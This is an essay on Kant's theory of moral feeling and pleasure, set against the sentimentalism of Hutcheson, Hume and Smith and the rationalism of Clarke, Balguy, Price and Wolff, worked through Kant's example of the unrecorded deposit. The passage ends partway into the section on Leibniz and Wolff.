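# Moral Pleasure and the Law of Reason: Kant's Account of Moral Feeling and Its Rivals

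## The question and the terms it needs

In the ethics of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), moral feeling is the capacity to feel pleasure that an action agrees with duty, or displeasure that it conflicts with duty. Most people know the pleasure of having done something right, particularly when it required a sacrifice. Eighteenth-century philosophers disagreed about its place in an account of morality. Sentimentalists such as Francis Hutcheson and David Hume held that morality begins in feelings of approval and disapproval. Kant held that a law of reason comes first and that the feeling follows from it.

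### The deposit

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant describes a man who has resolved to increase his fortune by every safe means. The man is holding money for an owner who has died and left no written record of the deposit, so nobody could prove that it exists. Kant's passage concerns only the temptation to keep the money, but suppose the man returns it to the owner's heirs and is glad afterwards that he did.

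We can ask what makes returning the money right, what moved the man to return it, and what his gladness is a response to. The answers can vary independently. Returning the money may be right because it belongs to the heirs, while the man acted in the hope of a reward and is glad because he got one. Or he may have acted because he saw that he owed it, and be glad for the same reason. Much of the disagreement between Kant and the sentimentalists is about whether an answer to one of these questions settles the others.

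Kant returned to the example of the deposit in *On the Common Saying* (1793), this time with circumstances that made honesty harder. He was replying to Christian Garve, a critic who could distinguish the wish to be happy from the wish to deserve happiness in his head but could not find the distinction in his heart. In this version, the trustee has lost everything through no fault of his own, and his wife and children are in want. The heirs are rich, hard-hearted and wasteful, and will never know about the money. Kant writes that a child of eight or nine, asked whether the trustee may keep it, will say no and add only that keeping it is wrong.

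A trustee who considers only his own happiness has a harder time deciding what to do. If he returns the money, the heirs might reward him, or he might gain a reputation for honesty that brings in business, but neither is certain. If he keeps it, people will wonder where it came from if he spends it quickly, and his family will sink further into hardship if he spends it slowly. Kant argues that the trustee cannot reach a firm answer this way, whereas he knows at once what his duty is.

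Kant predicts the child's answer but does not report asking any child. Even if the prediction is correct, it counts against only one rival, the view that "right" means "to my advantage". A sentimentalist can fully accept it, because a child who calls something wrong but cannot say why may well be expressing a feeling of disapproval.

### Maxims, incentives and duty

A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, stating what the person does and for what purpose. Kant observes that a man may make it his maxim to avenge every injury and still see that this is his own rule and not a law for everybody. The moral law is the principle that one should act only on maxims one can will as universal law. For beings open to temptation, it is a categorical imperative, an unconditional command. The advice to work and save when young to avoid poverty in old age is only a hypothetical imperative, which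 does not apply to someone who does not expect to grow old or who has other means.

An inclination is a habitual desire that rests on feeling, such as the man's avarice. An incentive (*Triebfeder*) is what moves a will that does not follow reason automatically. Ware (2014), in *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation*, finds no English translation of *Triebfeder* satisfying. He sees a good case for "driving spring", which at least keeps the image of a part that sets a mechanism going, but settles for "incentive".

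People can do what duty requires for different reasons. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork* in English, Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. The shopkeeper treats his customers honestly because his own advantage requires it, so he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. Kant says that an action has legality if it conforms to duty, and morality if the person also does it from duty. A trustee who returns a deposit in the hope of a reward also acts with legality but without morality.

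A harder example is the philanthropist who helps others because he enjoys spreading joy. Kant calls such conduct amiable and praiseworthy but denies that it has true moral worth. Then grief extinguishes the man's sympathy, and he helps anyway, simply because he ought to. Kant holds that his action has genuine moral worth only now. Grief removes the competing motive and leaves duty as the only one. The example is consistent with being glad once the deed is done, so it does not show that a good deed has to be joyless.

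The man with the deposit also cannot infer his motive from his gladness. In the 1793 essay, Kant concedes that no one can be certain of having done a duty completely unselfishly, because no one can observe the absence of a hidden motive. He allows that perhaps no one has ever done a duty that way. But he thinks people can know that they ought to act unselfishly and that they are striving to.

### The universal-law test

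For Kant, whether an action is right or wrong depends on whether its maxim passes a test. The test has four steps when applied to the deposit.

1. State the maxim, including its purpose. "To increase my fortune, I will deny holding a deposit whenever no one can prove that I have it."
2. Turn it into a law for everyone. All trustees deny all deposits that no one can prove.
3. Work out what that world would be like. Owners would know what to expect and would stop handing over money on trust. Kant concludes that there would be no deposits at all. Strictly, deposits with a written record might survive, but the maxim depends on the unrecorded kind.
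4. Ask whether one can will the maxim and the law together. The man wills to profit from an unrecorded deposit, and he also wills a world in which nobody makes one. The maxim fails.

G. W. F. Hegel objected in 1803 that a world without deposits contains no contradiction, and that Kant finds one only because he has already assumed that there ought to be property. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, replies that the contradiction lies in the agent's will rather than in the world Hegel describes. The agent intends to use the deposit system while also willing a world without it. Kant need not assume that everyone wants deposits, because the agent already wants to use one to get rich.

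The reply seems right, but the deposit case complicates it. The man already has the money, so he would lose nothing today if trust collapsed tomorrow. The contradiction appears only if the law holds throughout, including when the owner was deciding whom to trust, because the man would then never have received the deposit.

Commentators also disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant has in mind. Korsgaard distinguishes a logical reading, on which the action becomes inconceivable once everyone does it, from a teleological one, on which the universal practice conflicts with a natural purpose. She defends a practical reading, on which the action would no longer achieve the agent's own purpose if everyone did it. The three readings differ little on abuses of a practice such as promising. They differ more on killing, which depends on no convention and remains possible however common it becomes.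 The practical reading can rule out murdering a rival to get a job, since wanting a job includes wanting to be secure in it, and nobody would be secure if murder were the usual way to get one. Korsgaard admits that killing from revenge or hatred is harder to rule out, because the killer wants nothing lasting that the universal practice would take away. The test is therefore strongest in cases like the deposit, where one person takes advantage of trust that other people maintain.

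Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, gives another account of where the contradiction lies. Kant's formula requires that one be able to will the maxim "simultaneously" as a universal law, and she argues that most interpreters ignore that word. On her reading, the agent must be able to will both that the maxim be his own and that it be a law for all. If he cannot, he contradicts himself in the ordinary sense of willing something and also willing its opposite. Jens Timmermann, in *A tale of two conflicts*, accepts the emphasis on simultaneity but holds that the test still takes place within the imagined world of the universal law, because the agent has to be understood as part of that world. The maxim of keeping the deposit fails on either view. However one describes the failure, it bears only on what is right, so a man could apply the test correctly and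 still keep the money.

### Pleasure, desire and cognition

Kant needs a theory of the mind to say what the gladness is. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he divides the mind's powers into cognition, desire and feeling. The trustee knows through cognition that the owner is dead and who the heirs are, and his resolve to return the money belongs to desire. His gladness belongs to feeling and gives him no further knowledge of the money or the heirs.

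Kant defines pleasure in a footnote to the preface of the second *Critique*, building on two other definitions. Life is a being's power to act according to the laws of the faculty of desire. The faculty of desire is its power to bring objects into existence through its ideas of them, as when someone has the idea of a finished house and builds it. Pleasure is the idea that an object or an action agrees with "the subjective conditions of life", that is, with this power to make one's ideas actual. Loosely, pleasure is the sense that something suits oneself as a being that acts.

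Ware illustrates the definition with a glass of wine. Someone who enjoys the taste represents the wine as agreeable, and when he sets himself to get some, he desires it. The wine is an object in the world, but its agreeableness concerns how he relates to it. Ware stresses that the definition doesn't tie pleasure to the senses or to inclination, so a person could also find an action, or even a law, agreeable.

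With the wine, pleasure comes first and desire follows. With the deposit, the man may first decide to return the money and then take pleasure in that decision. Kant says he deliberately framed his definition to leave open whether pleasure must always precede desire. The usual definition in psychology could make pleasure the basis of all desire. The highest principle of ethics would then rest, by definition and without argument, on experience of what people happen to enjoy. Kant's later division of pleasures, into those that precede the law and those that can only follow it, depends on leaving this question open. But his definition does not support his own view, since someone who believes that every desire rests on pleasure can also accept it.

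### Judgment and motivation

"Sentimentalism" and "rationalism" each cover two views, one about moral judgment and one about moral motivation, and a philosopher can hold either of the two without the other. A sentimentalist about judgment holds that judging an action right consists in or depends on a feeling of approval. A rationalist about judgment holds that people can find out what is right by reasoning, without relying on a prior feeling. A sentimentalist about motivation holds that a moral judgment moves a person only with the help of a feeling or desire that reasoning did not produce. A rationalist about motivation holds that seeing by reason that an action is right can be enough to move a person, even if this insight works by producing a feeling.

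Someone can be a rationalist about judgment and a sentimentalist about motivation. On this view, the trustee works out by reasoning that he owes the money, but he would leave it in the drawer if he had no sympathy for the heirs and no wish to think well of himself. The opposite combination, in which feeling reveals what is right and reason motivates us to do it, is also consistent, though it is harder to see why anyone would want to hold it.

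Kant's development shows that answering one of the two questions does not settle the other. As Ware recounts, Kant's 1762 essay for a prize competition praised Hutcheson and left open whether cognition or feeling decides the first principles of morality. By 1770 Kant was saying that people know moral concepts through the pure understanding, which answered the question about judgment but not the one about motivation. In a 1773 letter to his former student Marcus Herz, he insisted that the highest ground of morality, though intellectual, must have the power to move people to act. According to a student's notes, he said in a lecture that a person who judges an action good is "still very far from doing" it, and that understanding how the judgment acquires its force would be the philosopher's stone, the substance with which alchemists hoped to make gold.

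### What "grounded in a law of reason" can mean

Kant's claim that moral pleasure has its ground in a law of reason can be read in more than one way. It may be the causal claim that a person's consciousness of the law produces the feeling. Kant often writes this way. In the *Groundwork* he treats respect, the feeling that consciousness of the moral law produces, as "self-wrought by a rational concept" and as an effect of the law on the person. In the 1793 essay he says that moral feeling is the effect of the will's determination and not its cause. He complains that those who put the pleasure first end up making an effect its own cause.

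The claim may instead be that the law justifies the pleasure, making it appropriate. The law can cause a pleasure without justifying it. If the trustee, thinking only of his duty, hands the money to an impostor whom he carelessly took for the heir, consciousness of the law produces his gladness, but he has no good reason to be glad of what he did. A pleasure can also be appropriate when the law did not cause it. Another trustee's parents might have praised him so steadily for honesty that he feels glad whenever he gives something back. If he returns the money to the right people, gladness is a fitting response, but it may owe nothing to any grasp of the law.

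On a third reading, the feeling is identical with willing the law, or is that willing as the person experiences it from within. The same footnote in the *Groundwork* gives this some support, because Kant there calls the law's immediate determination of the will, together with the consciousness of it, "respect". He then calls respect an effect of the law. The two statements are consistent if the effect is the determination of the will itself, but not if it is a further feeling that the determination causes, since nothing is its own effect. Either way, this reading does not explain well why the trustee is still glad the next morning, when the willing is over.

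The choice of reading affects what could count as evidence. If a psychologist traced the man's gladness entirely to his upbringing, that would be evidence against the causal claim but not against the claim that he was right to be glad.

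## Hutcheson, Hume and Smith: moral approval begins in feeling

Sentimentalists start from the trustee's gladness and from the approval of people who hear what he did. Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith developed this view in eighteenth-century Ireland and Scotland. Hutcheson wrote his main works on it in Dublin and later taught Smith at Glasgow. Hume read him, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* notes that Kant cited him. Hutcheson, Hume and Smith agreed that approving of an action is fundamentally a matter of feeling something about it. They had to explain how people whose feelings differ can agree about what is right.

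### The moral sense

Hutcheson's first opponents were moralists such as Thomas Hobbes and Bernard Mandeville, who explained approval by self-interest. On their view, people praise an action because they expect to benefit from it or from others like it. In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), Hutcheson replies with pairs of cases in which the benefit or harm is the same but our response differs. A fruitful field and a generous friend may be equally useful to us, but we love only the friend. Two men may do us the same service, one because he likes to see us happy and the other because he hopes to gain by it, and we feel quite differently about them. A cheating trustee may harm us no more than a falling beam or a storm, but we resent only the trustee. In each pair, our response depends on the attitude we think someone had towards us.

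People can also admire what harms them. Hutcheson imagines skilled workers who flee persecution abroad and settle in our country, where their trades support the poor and enrich almost everyone. In a nearby country, public-spirited magistrates fight a long war against a tyrant and found a republic that becomes our rival in trade. (He has the Dutch revolt against Spain in mind.) The refugees have done us far more good, yet Hutcheson is confident that every reader will admire the magistrates more. Similarly, a traveller who digs up an ancient Greek treasure owes more to the miser who hid it than to any Greek hero, but he does not admire the miser.

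Hutcheson concludes that people have a moral sense, a disposition to find actions amiable or odious when they observe them, before any thought of personal gain or loss. It leads us to take pleasure in actions done from kindness and to love the people who do them. The moral sense requires no innate ideas, just as someone can enjoy a harmonious tune without knowing any mathematics. We may accept a reward for wronging an orphan, but the reward cannot make us approve of what we do, any more than a doctor's advice can make a foul medicine taste pleasant. A trustee who keeps a deposit for profit may therefore still dislike himself for it.

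For Hutcheson, the moral sense responds to affections, so his model of virtue is close to the cheerful philanthropist to whom Kant denied true moral worth. Hutcheson says that justice without regard to the good of mankind would suit a pair of scales better than a rational agent. But he could accept Kant's prediction about the child, because he thought people admire honesty and hate treachery almost at first sight, without the long calculations of interest that only philosophers can follow.

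These cases are strong evidence that approval is not the perception of a benefit to oneself, but weaker evidence that it comes from a sense. Perhaps we see by reason that the trustee owed us something and the storm did not, and our resentment follows. Gilbert Burnet, a chaplain to George I, objected along these lines in the *London Journal* in 1725. Aaron Garrett recounts in his introduction to Hutcheson's *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728) that Burnet asked how we can know that the moral sense does not deceive us. Burnet held that reason finds an action good and pleasure comes afterwards. Hutcheson replied in the second part of that book, the *Illustrations on the Moral Sense*.

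### Exciting and justifying reasons

Hutcheson begins his reply by separating choice from approval. People often do things they disapprove of, and they approve of actions done before they were born, which they could not have chosen. So when we ask for the reason for an action, we can mean two things. An exciting reason is a truth about the action that moves the agent to do it. For example, a lover of luxury pursues wealth because it buys pleasures. A justifying reason is a truth about the action that makes us approve of it. For example, we approve of risking one's life in a just war because it protects one's fellow citizens. Hutcheson took the distinction from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who had applied it to the reasons for going to war.

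Hutcheson argues that every exciting reason presupposes an affection, by which he means a desire such as self-love or benevolence. A lover of luxury can say that he wants wealth because it brings pleasure and ease, but he can offer no further truth to explain why he wants pleasure. His instinct to pursue pleasure moves him, not the truth that he has it, just as rhubarb strengthens the stomach and a proposition about rhubarb doesn't. Similarly, a benevolent man who risks his life for his country can give no further reason for caring about the happiness of mankind. If every end needed a further reason, people would desire each thing for the sake of another without limit, and nothing would be an ultimate end.

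A truth does not move a person unless it engages his affections. Telling a man who cares about nobody else that a hundred happy people are more than one will not move him, just as telling a man with no wish for heaps of stones that a hundred stones are more than one will not move him. Hume later used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that reason alone cannot move the will.

Hutcheson argues in the same way about justifying reasons. An action's fitness for its end cannot justify it, because the worst actions may be well suited to their ends. Secrecy helps a conspiracy succeed, for example, but that does not justify the secrecy. The justification must therefore concern the ultimate end. Suppose this is the public good, and someone asks why we approve of pursuing it. If we answer that God wills it, we have to explain why we approve of doing what God wills. If we add that God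 is our benefactor, we have to explain why we approve of doing what benefactors want. If we answer that it is best for everyone to be happy, "best" means either "morally best", which repeats the claim, or "happiest", which leaves open why we approve of other people's happiness. Hutcheson concludes that the questions end only when we reach something that the moral sense approves.

He also rejects the idea that good actions are simply those that conform to truth. It is true both that secure property encourages industry and that robbery discourages it. People can state as many truths about robbery as about respect for property, so truth alone cannot determine which is good.

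If the trustee protests that he simply ought to return the money, Hutcheson thinks this can have only two clear meanings. Either the trustee needs to return it for his own happiness, or every spectator, and the trustee himself on reflection, must approve of his returning it and disapprove of his keeping it. This approval comes from the moral sense. In *Kant on Moral Satisfaction*, Walschots (2017) explains Kant's objection that people can feel this satisfaction only if they already recognize a duty.

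Hutcheson's chain of questions shows that justification has to stop somewhere, but not that it has to stop at a feeling. He assumes that to justify an action is to justify its end, whereas Kant's universal-law test applies to the maxim. Hutcheson could still ask why we approve of acting on maxims that pass the test. A Kantian would answer that willing a maxim that fails involves a contradiction, and Hutcheson would then have to show that this answer also relies on a feeling.

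### Approval as a kind of pleasure

Hutcheson says that approval involves pleasure. Hume goes further in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and says that approval is a pleasure. In his account, recognizing virtue is just feeling a particular kind of satisfaction when contemplating a character. He writes that "the very feeling constitutes our praise or admiration." Someone who feels this satisfaction at the trustee's honesty already approves of it and doesn't need to infer that it is a virtue, just as someone who enjoys a wine has already judged it good.

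Hume explains why we don't call wine virtuous even though it pleases us: the word "pleasure" covers sensations that have little in common. Good music and good wine both please us, but we do not call the wine harmonious or praise the flavour of the music. Moral pleasure arises only when we consider a character in general, apart from our own interest. An enemy's good qualities may therefore win our esteem even though they hurt us. Hume admits that people easily confuse moral feelings with those that come from self-interest, and so usually think an enemy vicious. They also find it hard to admit that an enemy has a musical voice, though someone with a fine ear and some self-command can do it.

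Hume therefore identifies moral pleasure partly by how it feels and partly by how it arises. On this account, a pleasure counts as moral approval only when the person has set his own interest aside, so he can be wrong about whether he approves, though Hume does not spell this out. The trustee's heirs may believe that they admire his honesty when they are merely pleased to have the money.

### Sympathy and the general point of view

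In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume uses sympathy to explain why a stranger's character should please anyone. By sympathy he means the process by which one person comes to share another's feeling, whatever that feeling is, rather than pity. He compares it to the way one taut string sets others vibrating.

1. We observe the causes or the effects of someone's feeling. We never observe the feeling itself.
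2. We infer the feeling and form an idea of it.
3. The idea becomes so lively that it turns into the feeling. Hume says that the sight of the bandages and the heated irons before an operation would fill him with pity and terror, although the surgeon had not yet begun.
4. When we think about a character, we also think of the people it tends to benefit, and we come to share their pleasure.
5. If we have left our own interest out of account, this shared pleasure makes us approve of the character.

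Kant's harder version of the deposit case seems to be a counterexample, since sympathy should favour the trustee's needy family over the rich heirs. Hume had already considered cases like this. He observes that judges "take from a poor man to give to a rich" and that a single just act may do more harm than good. But the whole system of property benefits everyone, and we approve of justice because we sympathize with the society that depends on that system.

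This does not quite settle the matter, because nobody knows about the deposit and keeping it would not weaken anyone's trust in the system. But Hume also holds that we approve or disapprove of lasting traits of character, and of actions only as signs of them. A man who keeps other people's money whenever he safely can is a danger to everyone who deals with him. Our feelings respond to a trait's usual effects even when circumstances prevent them, just as we still esteem a good man locked in a dungeon where he can help nobody. Hume can therefore explain why an observer would condemn the trustee for keeping the money, but it is less clear that he has given the trustee a reason to return it.

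Hume himself raises another difficulty. We sympathize more with friends than with strangers and more with compatriots than with foreigners, yet we approve equally of the same qualities in China and in England. If sympathy varies while esteem stays the same, it seems esteem cannot come from sympathy. Hume first answers that other accounts of moral feeling face the same difficulty, since moral feelings grow fainter with distance whatever their origin. He then explains that people correct for distance by judging from "steady and general points of view".

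Hume compares a near benefactor with a distant one. A man has a diligent and faithful servant, and he has also read about Marcus Brutus, the Roman who helped to kill Julius Caesar and whom Hume regards as a great patriot. The man loves the servant more, because the servant helps him every day, while Brutus served people who died many centuries ago. To judge their characters, he disregards his own benefit from the servant's diligence. He then sympathizes with the people who dealt with each man, which for Brutus means his fellow Romans. He also recognizes that if he had been as close to Brutus as he is to his servant, he would have admired Brutus much more than the servant. He concludes that Brutus had the more admirable character, though he may still love the servant more. People correct for distance in the same way when they see a beautiful face from twenty paces. They do not call it less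 beautiful, even though it gives them less pleasure than it would close up.

This also explains why observers agree. If each judged by his own interests, they would constantly contradict one another, and each would contradict himself when a stranger became a friend. The only interests that look the same to every observer are those of the person being judged and the people around him. Observers who want to talk to one another therefore have a practical reason to judge from those people's point of view, and because human minds are alike, they will tend to feel the same way when they do. Hume can explain agreement by similar minds and the need for a common language, without a law of reason.

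The correction creates a problem for Hume's account of approval. The man does not feel more admiration for Brutus than for his servant, but he knows that he would if he were closer to Brutus. Hume concedes that experience teaches us to correct our feelings, or at least our language where the feelings are too hard to change. But if the man's verdict on Brutus is a belief about what he would feel, it is not itself a feeling, and Hume can no longer say that to approve is always to feel a certain pleasure. He can still say that approval depends on feeling, because the belief would make no sense to someone who had never admired anybody. That is enough for sentimentalism about judgment, though it gives reasoning a larger role in judgment.

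### Smith's impartial spectator

Smith begins *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) by denying, like Hutcheson, that people are wholly selfish. He says they take an interest in other people's happiness even if they gain nothing from it except the pleasure of seeing it. But his account of sympathy differs from Hume's. Hume thinks we share a feeling that we believe the other person has, while Smith thinks we respond mainly to the other person's situation. EBSCO's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments by Adam Smith*, a summary of the book, points out that this is why people can sympathize with the dead, who feel nothing.

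Smith explains approval by comparing what a spectator feels when he imagines a situation with what the person in it feels, since the two may not match. In the chapter *Of Sympathy*, he writes that to approve of another person's passions is the same as to observe that we entirely sympathize with them. Suppose someone is furious about a small insult. If we imagine receiving the insult and find that we would be only mildly annoyed, we think his anger excessive.

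In a passage reprinted in AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide*, Smith says that we judge our own conduct by imagining how a fair judge would see it. If we can enter fully into our own motives from that position, we approve of them. Smith thinks that someone who grew up without human company could no more think about the beauty or deformity of his own mind than about that of his own face.

Smith argues that conscience is more than concern about what the neighbours think, because people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. He calls this desire the love of praiseworthiness and separates it from the love of praise, since a person can want to deserve a good opinion whether or not he gets it. He writes that "Man naturally desires, not only to be loved, but to be lovely", where "lovely" means deserving of love. Smith suggests that a woman who paints her face can take little pleasure in compliments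 on her complexion, because they remind her of what people would say if they saw her real one. A man who has acted well can be content even if nobody finds out, because he imagines the approval of people who knew the facts and sympathizes with it.

The trustee in Kant's 1793 essay is in this position, since the heirs will never know about the money. Smith can explain why the trustee is glad to have returned it even without an audience. He also predicts that a trustee who kept the money would feel something of the shame of exposure, even if he were certain that nobody would ever find out.

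Smith thinks that the love of praise depends largely on the love of praiseworthiness, though a critic could say that the second is only a refined form of the first. In Smith's view, we value praise mostly as a sign that we deserve it, which would explain why other people's opinions matter more to us when we are less sure of our own. He knew two mathematicians, Robert Simson of Glasgow and Matthew Stewart of Edinburgh, who could prove that they were right and never seemed troubled when the public ignored their best work. The playwright Racine, who had no such proof that *Phèdre* was a good play, resolved to write no more for the stage after its cool reception. But Smith admits that this is only part of the truth. A man who wanted a verdict only to learn whether he was in the right would never bribe the judges, yet people well above the common level sometimes seek praise by unfair means.

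In Smith's account, people who disagree can reach agreement by consulting the same imagined spectator. The spectator has no stake in the quarrel and knows the facts, so each person has to set aside self-interest and mistaken beliefs to share his view. Smith calls him "the man within the breast" and describes him as a higher court to which people can appeal against the judgments of those around them.

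### What these corrections can and cannot repair

Critics of sentimentalism object that feelings vary too much to support a common morality. The reply depends on why they vary. If the cause is distance or self-interest, the general point of view and the impartial spectator both correct for it. If the cause is ignorance of the facts, reasoning can help. In Hutcheson's example, a compassionate person thinks it cruel to execute a criminal, then learns how much good the punishment does overall and approves of it with the same moral sense that condemned it before. People also respond more warmly to a benevolent man whose plans succeed than to one whose plans fail through bad luck, but, as Hume notes, they do not call the successful man more virtuous.

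These corrections apply to our judgment and may not change our conduct. Hume says that a badly designed house may displease me because I sympathize with its owner, but I may still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. He also grants that people rarely love what is distant from them and does them no good, and that they rarely forgive those who oppose their interests, however justly. The trustee can therefore judge from the general point of view that he should return the money, and still keep it.

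Smith's spectator also depends on real spectators more than a court of appeal should. Smith concedes that when everyone around us condemns us, the man within the breast gives his verdict in our favour "with fear and hesitation". He gives the example of Jean Calas, an innocent man whom a court in Toulouse put to death for murdering his son. When a monk urged him to confess, Calas asked whether the monk himself could believe him guilty. Smith thinks that only an appeal to God can effectively comfort people in such a position. His account is psychologically convincing, but it suggests that the inner judge has learned his standards from the people whose errors he is supposed to correct.

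An error that a whole society shares is harder still to correct. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Adam Smith* (2022) stresses that, for Smith, people are born without moral sentiments, develop them over their lives, and often change them. If everyone in a slaveholding society has learned to feel nothing for slaves, a spectator raised there could be perfectly fair between one slaveholder and another and still see nothing wrong. Hume's general point of view does better here, because it includes everyone who has dealings with the slaveholder, slaves among them, whether they are our acquaintances or strangers. But Hume relies on sympathy to make their suffering count, and the observer's upbringing may have dulled that sympathy. AdamSmithWorks' *Conscience and Moral Rules in Adam Smith* finds that Smith grows more cautious about people's ability to judge well as the book goes on.

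Two people may also have different moral senses. Hutcheson imagines one man whose moral sense approves of benevolence and another whose moral sense approves of malice. Each would think the other's sense perverted. A rational observer with no moral sense could work out that the benevolent man is likely to have a happier life, since other people will return his kindness, but could not see that his sense is morally better. Hutcheson says we may call a palate healthy if it enjoys wholesome food, but we do not call the palate itself sweet or bitter. Neither more information nor an impartial standpoint would change the malicious man's mind, because he would still delight in other people's suffering.

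The sentimentalists trusted that human beings do not differ this much. Hume writes that no nation or person has ever been without moral feelings. Even if he is right, this shows only that everyone approves of something. Sentimentalists can explain moral agreement as far as people share the same feelings. Kant wanted a morality that binds every rational being, including one who takes pleasure in malice. A sentimentalist can condemn such a being and try to restrain it, but cannot show that it has made a mistake in reasoning.

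## Rationalists before Kant: pleasure as the perception of truth or perfection

Several philosophers before Kant thought that a man who delights in malice makes a mistake of reason. In Britain, Samuel Clarke, John Balguy and Richard Price held that we perceive by reason that an action is right, much as we perceive a truth of arithmetic, and that pleasure follows. In Germany, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, Christian Wolff and Alexander Baumgarten held that pleasure is itself a perception, often a confused one, of something's perfection. Kant grew up with the German theory and taught from Baumgarten's textbooks, so he knew it well when he attacked it.

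### Clarke on fitness

Clarke, an English clergyman, set out his view in lectures that he published as *A Discourse concerning the Unchangeable Obligations of Natural Religion*. In the part reprinted as CCEL's *Proposition I*, he argues that people stand in various relations to one another and to God, and that some ways of acting suit these relations while others do not. He calls this suitability "fitness". If an innocent man's life is in my power, it is fitter for me to save him than to let him die, even if I have never promised him anything. Clarke thinks this is as plain as that one number is larger than another. He means that saving the man is fit in itself, whatever God commands or I stand to gain.

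Clarke's main target is Hobbes, who held that nothing is unjust until people have made agreements. Hobbes admits that without agreements people would destroy one another, and that it is reasonable to make agreements to prevent this. Clarke replies that the destruction must then have been unreasonable before anyone agreed to anything. Hobbes can answer that each person has a selfish reason to avoid being killed and needs no notion of wrongness to see it. Clarke's other objection is harder to answer, because if nothing is right or wrong before people make agreements, it is unclear why anyone ought to keep them.

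Clarke knows that people disagree about difficult cases and that laws differ between countries. He compares this to a painter blending one colour into another so gradually that no one can see the boundary, although the colours remain entirely different. Sparta let its young men steal, and people can argue whether that was unjust, because the members of a society may agree to hold property on unusual terms. But no law could make it right to murder whomever one met or to break every promise.

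According to Clarke, a person cannot help accepting that he ought to do what is right, just as someone who follows a proof cannot help accepting its conclusion, but he is free not to do it. So a trustee who keeps a deposit for himself knows that he is doing wrong, and he condemns himself. If he resists the temptation, "his own mind commends and applauds him", and his gladness is approval of having acted on what he already knew.

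Clarke's evidence that even wicked people have this knowledge is that any robber would rather get the same money without the crime, even if he were certain to escape punishment. We also dislike a traitor whose treachery has made us rich. Hutcheson could accept both observations and explain them by the moral sense.

The comparison with arithmetic does more to explain why wrongdoing is absurd than why seeing what is right should move anyone, since knowing that two and two make four does not move people to act. In his sermons, Clarke says that appetites and passions "excite and move men to act", while reason directs them to their proper objects. Eggers (2019), in *Moral motivation in early-18th century moral rationalism*, cites such passages to argue that Clarke never thought belief alone could move a person. He concludes the same about Wolff, Burnet, Balguy and Price. He still counts them all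 as rationalists about motivation, because on his reading they thought that rational insight produces the feeling or desire that moves people.

The evidence for Clarke is less clear than for the others. Clarke says that a judgment is only the "moral motive" of an act of will, and that the real cause of the act is the agent's own power to set himself in motion. He does not say outright that feelings come between this power and the action, so Eggers has to infer it.

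### Balguy and Price answer the sentimentalists

Hutcheson ridiculed the idea that knowing the relations of things "could excite to Action when we proposed no End". Hume continued the attack on relations in the *Treatise* with the example of a sapling that outgrows and kills its parent oak. The sapling seems to stand in the same relation to the oak as a man who murders his father does to his father, but nobody blames the sapling. A rationalist can reply that the relations differ, because the man knows who his father is and intends his death. Hume also demanded that rationalists show that perceiving the relation would move every rational being, since knowing what is virtuous is different from willing it. This is harder to answer. Hume thought that nobody could know it without experience, because he held that only experience shows what causes what. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of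 Morals* (1751), he asks whether moral judgments should be the same for "every rational intelligent being" or depend on how human beings happen to be made.

Balguy, another English clergyman, had already answered Hutcheson in *The Foundation of Moral Goodness* (1728–29). Hutcheson had asked what truth could be an "exciting reason" for a virtuous action, one that moves a man to do it. Balguy replies that the man's approval of the action is reason enough unless a stronger one overrides it. People perceive by reason that the action is right and approve of it. Those who attend properly to virtue come to love it, and this affection prompts them to act. Balguy therefore agrees with Hutcheson that people act only for ends they care about, but he denies that they must care before they judge. The moral person aims at doing right, as an enquirer aims at truth, whether or not it benefits them.

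Balguy grants that people, being weak and thoughtless, also need other instincts to keep them to their duty. He thinks virtue would have been possible without these instincts, but rarer. Eggers suggests that Balguy may mean instincts such as the fear of punishment, in which case love of virtue would still be necessary.

Price, a Welsh minister, published *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* in 1758. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price*, he was strongly influenced by Ralph Cudworth, an earlier defender of unchangeable moral truths. Price argues that "right" cannot mean "commanded" or "productive of happiness". If it meant the second, saying that it is right to produce happiness would be saying only that producing happiness produces happiness. He concludes that the idea of right is simple, meaning that we cannot break it down into other ideas.

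John Locke had traced all ideas to the senses and to the mind's awareness of its own workings. Price adds a further source, the understanding, which he thinks gives us new ideas when it compares and judges things. It perceives right and wrong by intuition, immediately and without a chain of argument. Price complains that critics who deny reason this role usually think only of deduction. Hutcheson had argued that the demand for justifications has to end with the moral sense. For Price, it can end with something the understanding simply sees. But he offers no way to settle disputes between people who claim to see different things.

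When we consider a virtuous action, Price says, we have "both a perception of the understanding, and a feeling of the heart". Seeing that the action is right always gives us some pleasure, and he thinks Hutcheson mistook this effect for its cause. Price finds a similar confusion in Balguy, who defined obligation as the state of mind that comes from perceiving a reason to act. For Price, that state is the motive, and the obligation is what the person perceives. He thinks it inconceivable that someone could be conscious that he ought to do something and "remain uninfluenced".

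Hutcheson could reply that a mind that comes to love virtue by contemplating it is just a mind with a moral sense. He and Price would then disagree about whether every rational being must have such a mind or whether God happened to give one to human beings. Price can say that people who knowingly do wrong felt drawn to do right but greed was stronger. A better test would be a trustee who sees that he owes the money and feels no pull at all towards returning it. Price would say that this man does not really see that he owes it. But if nobody without the motive can count as seeing the obligation, Price has partly settled the question by his definition of "seeing", and he has still not explained why the perception moves people.

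### Leibniz and Wolff on perfection

Leibniz and his followers connect perception with pleasure more closely than the British rationalists do. In *Principles of Nature and Grace* (1714), Leibniz says that music charms us because of numerical relations between vibrations, which the soul counts without our noticing. The pleasure is a perception of order, but a confused one, because the listener cannot say what the order consists in.

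Wolff turned this idea into a system. He defines perfection as the agreement of many parts with one another. A clock is perfect, for example, if its parts work together to show the right time. He thinks the soul's only basic power is to have perceptions, and that cognition and desire are different effects of this power. His account of how a perception leads to desire has four steps.
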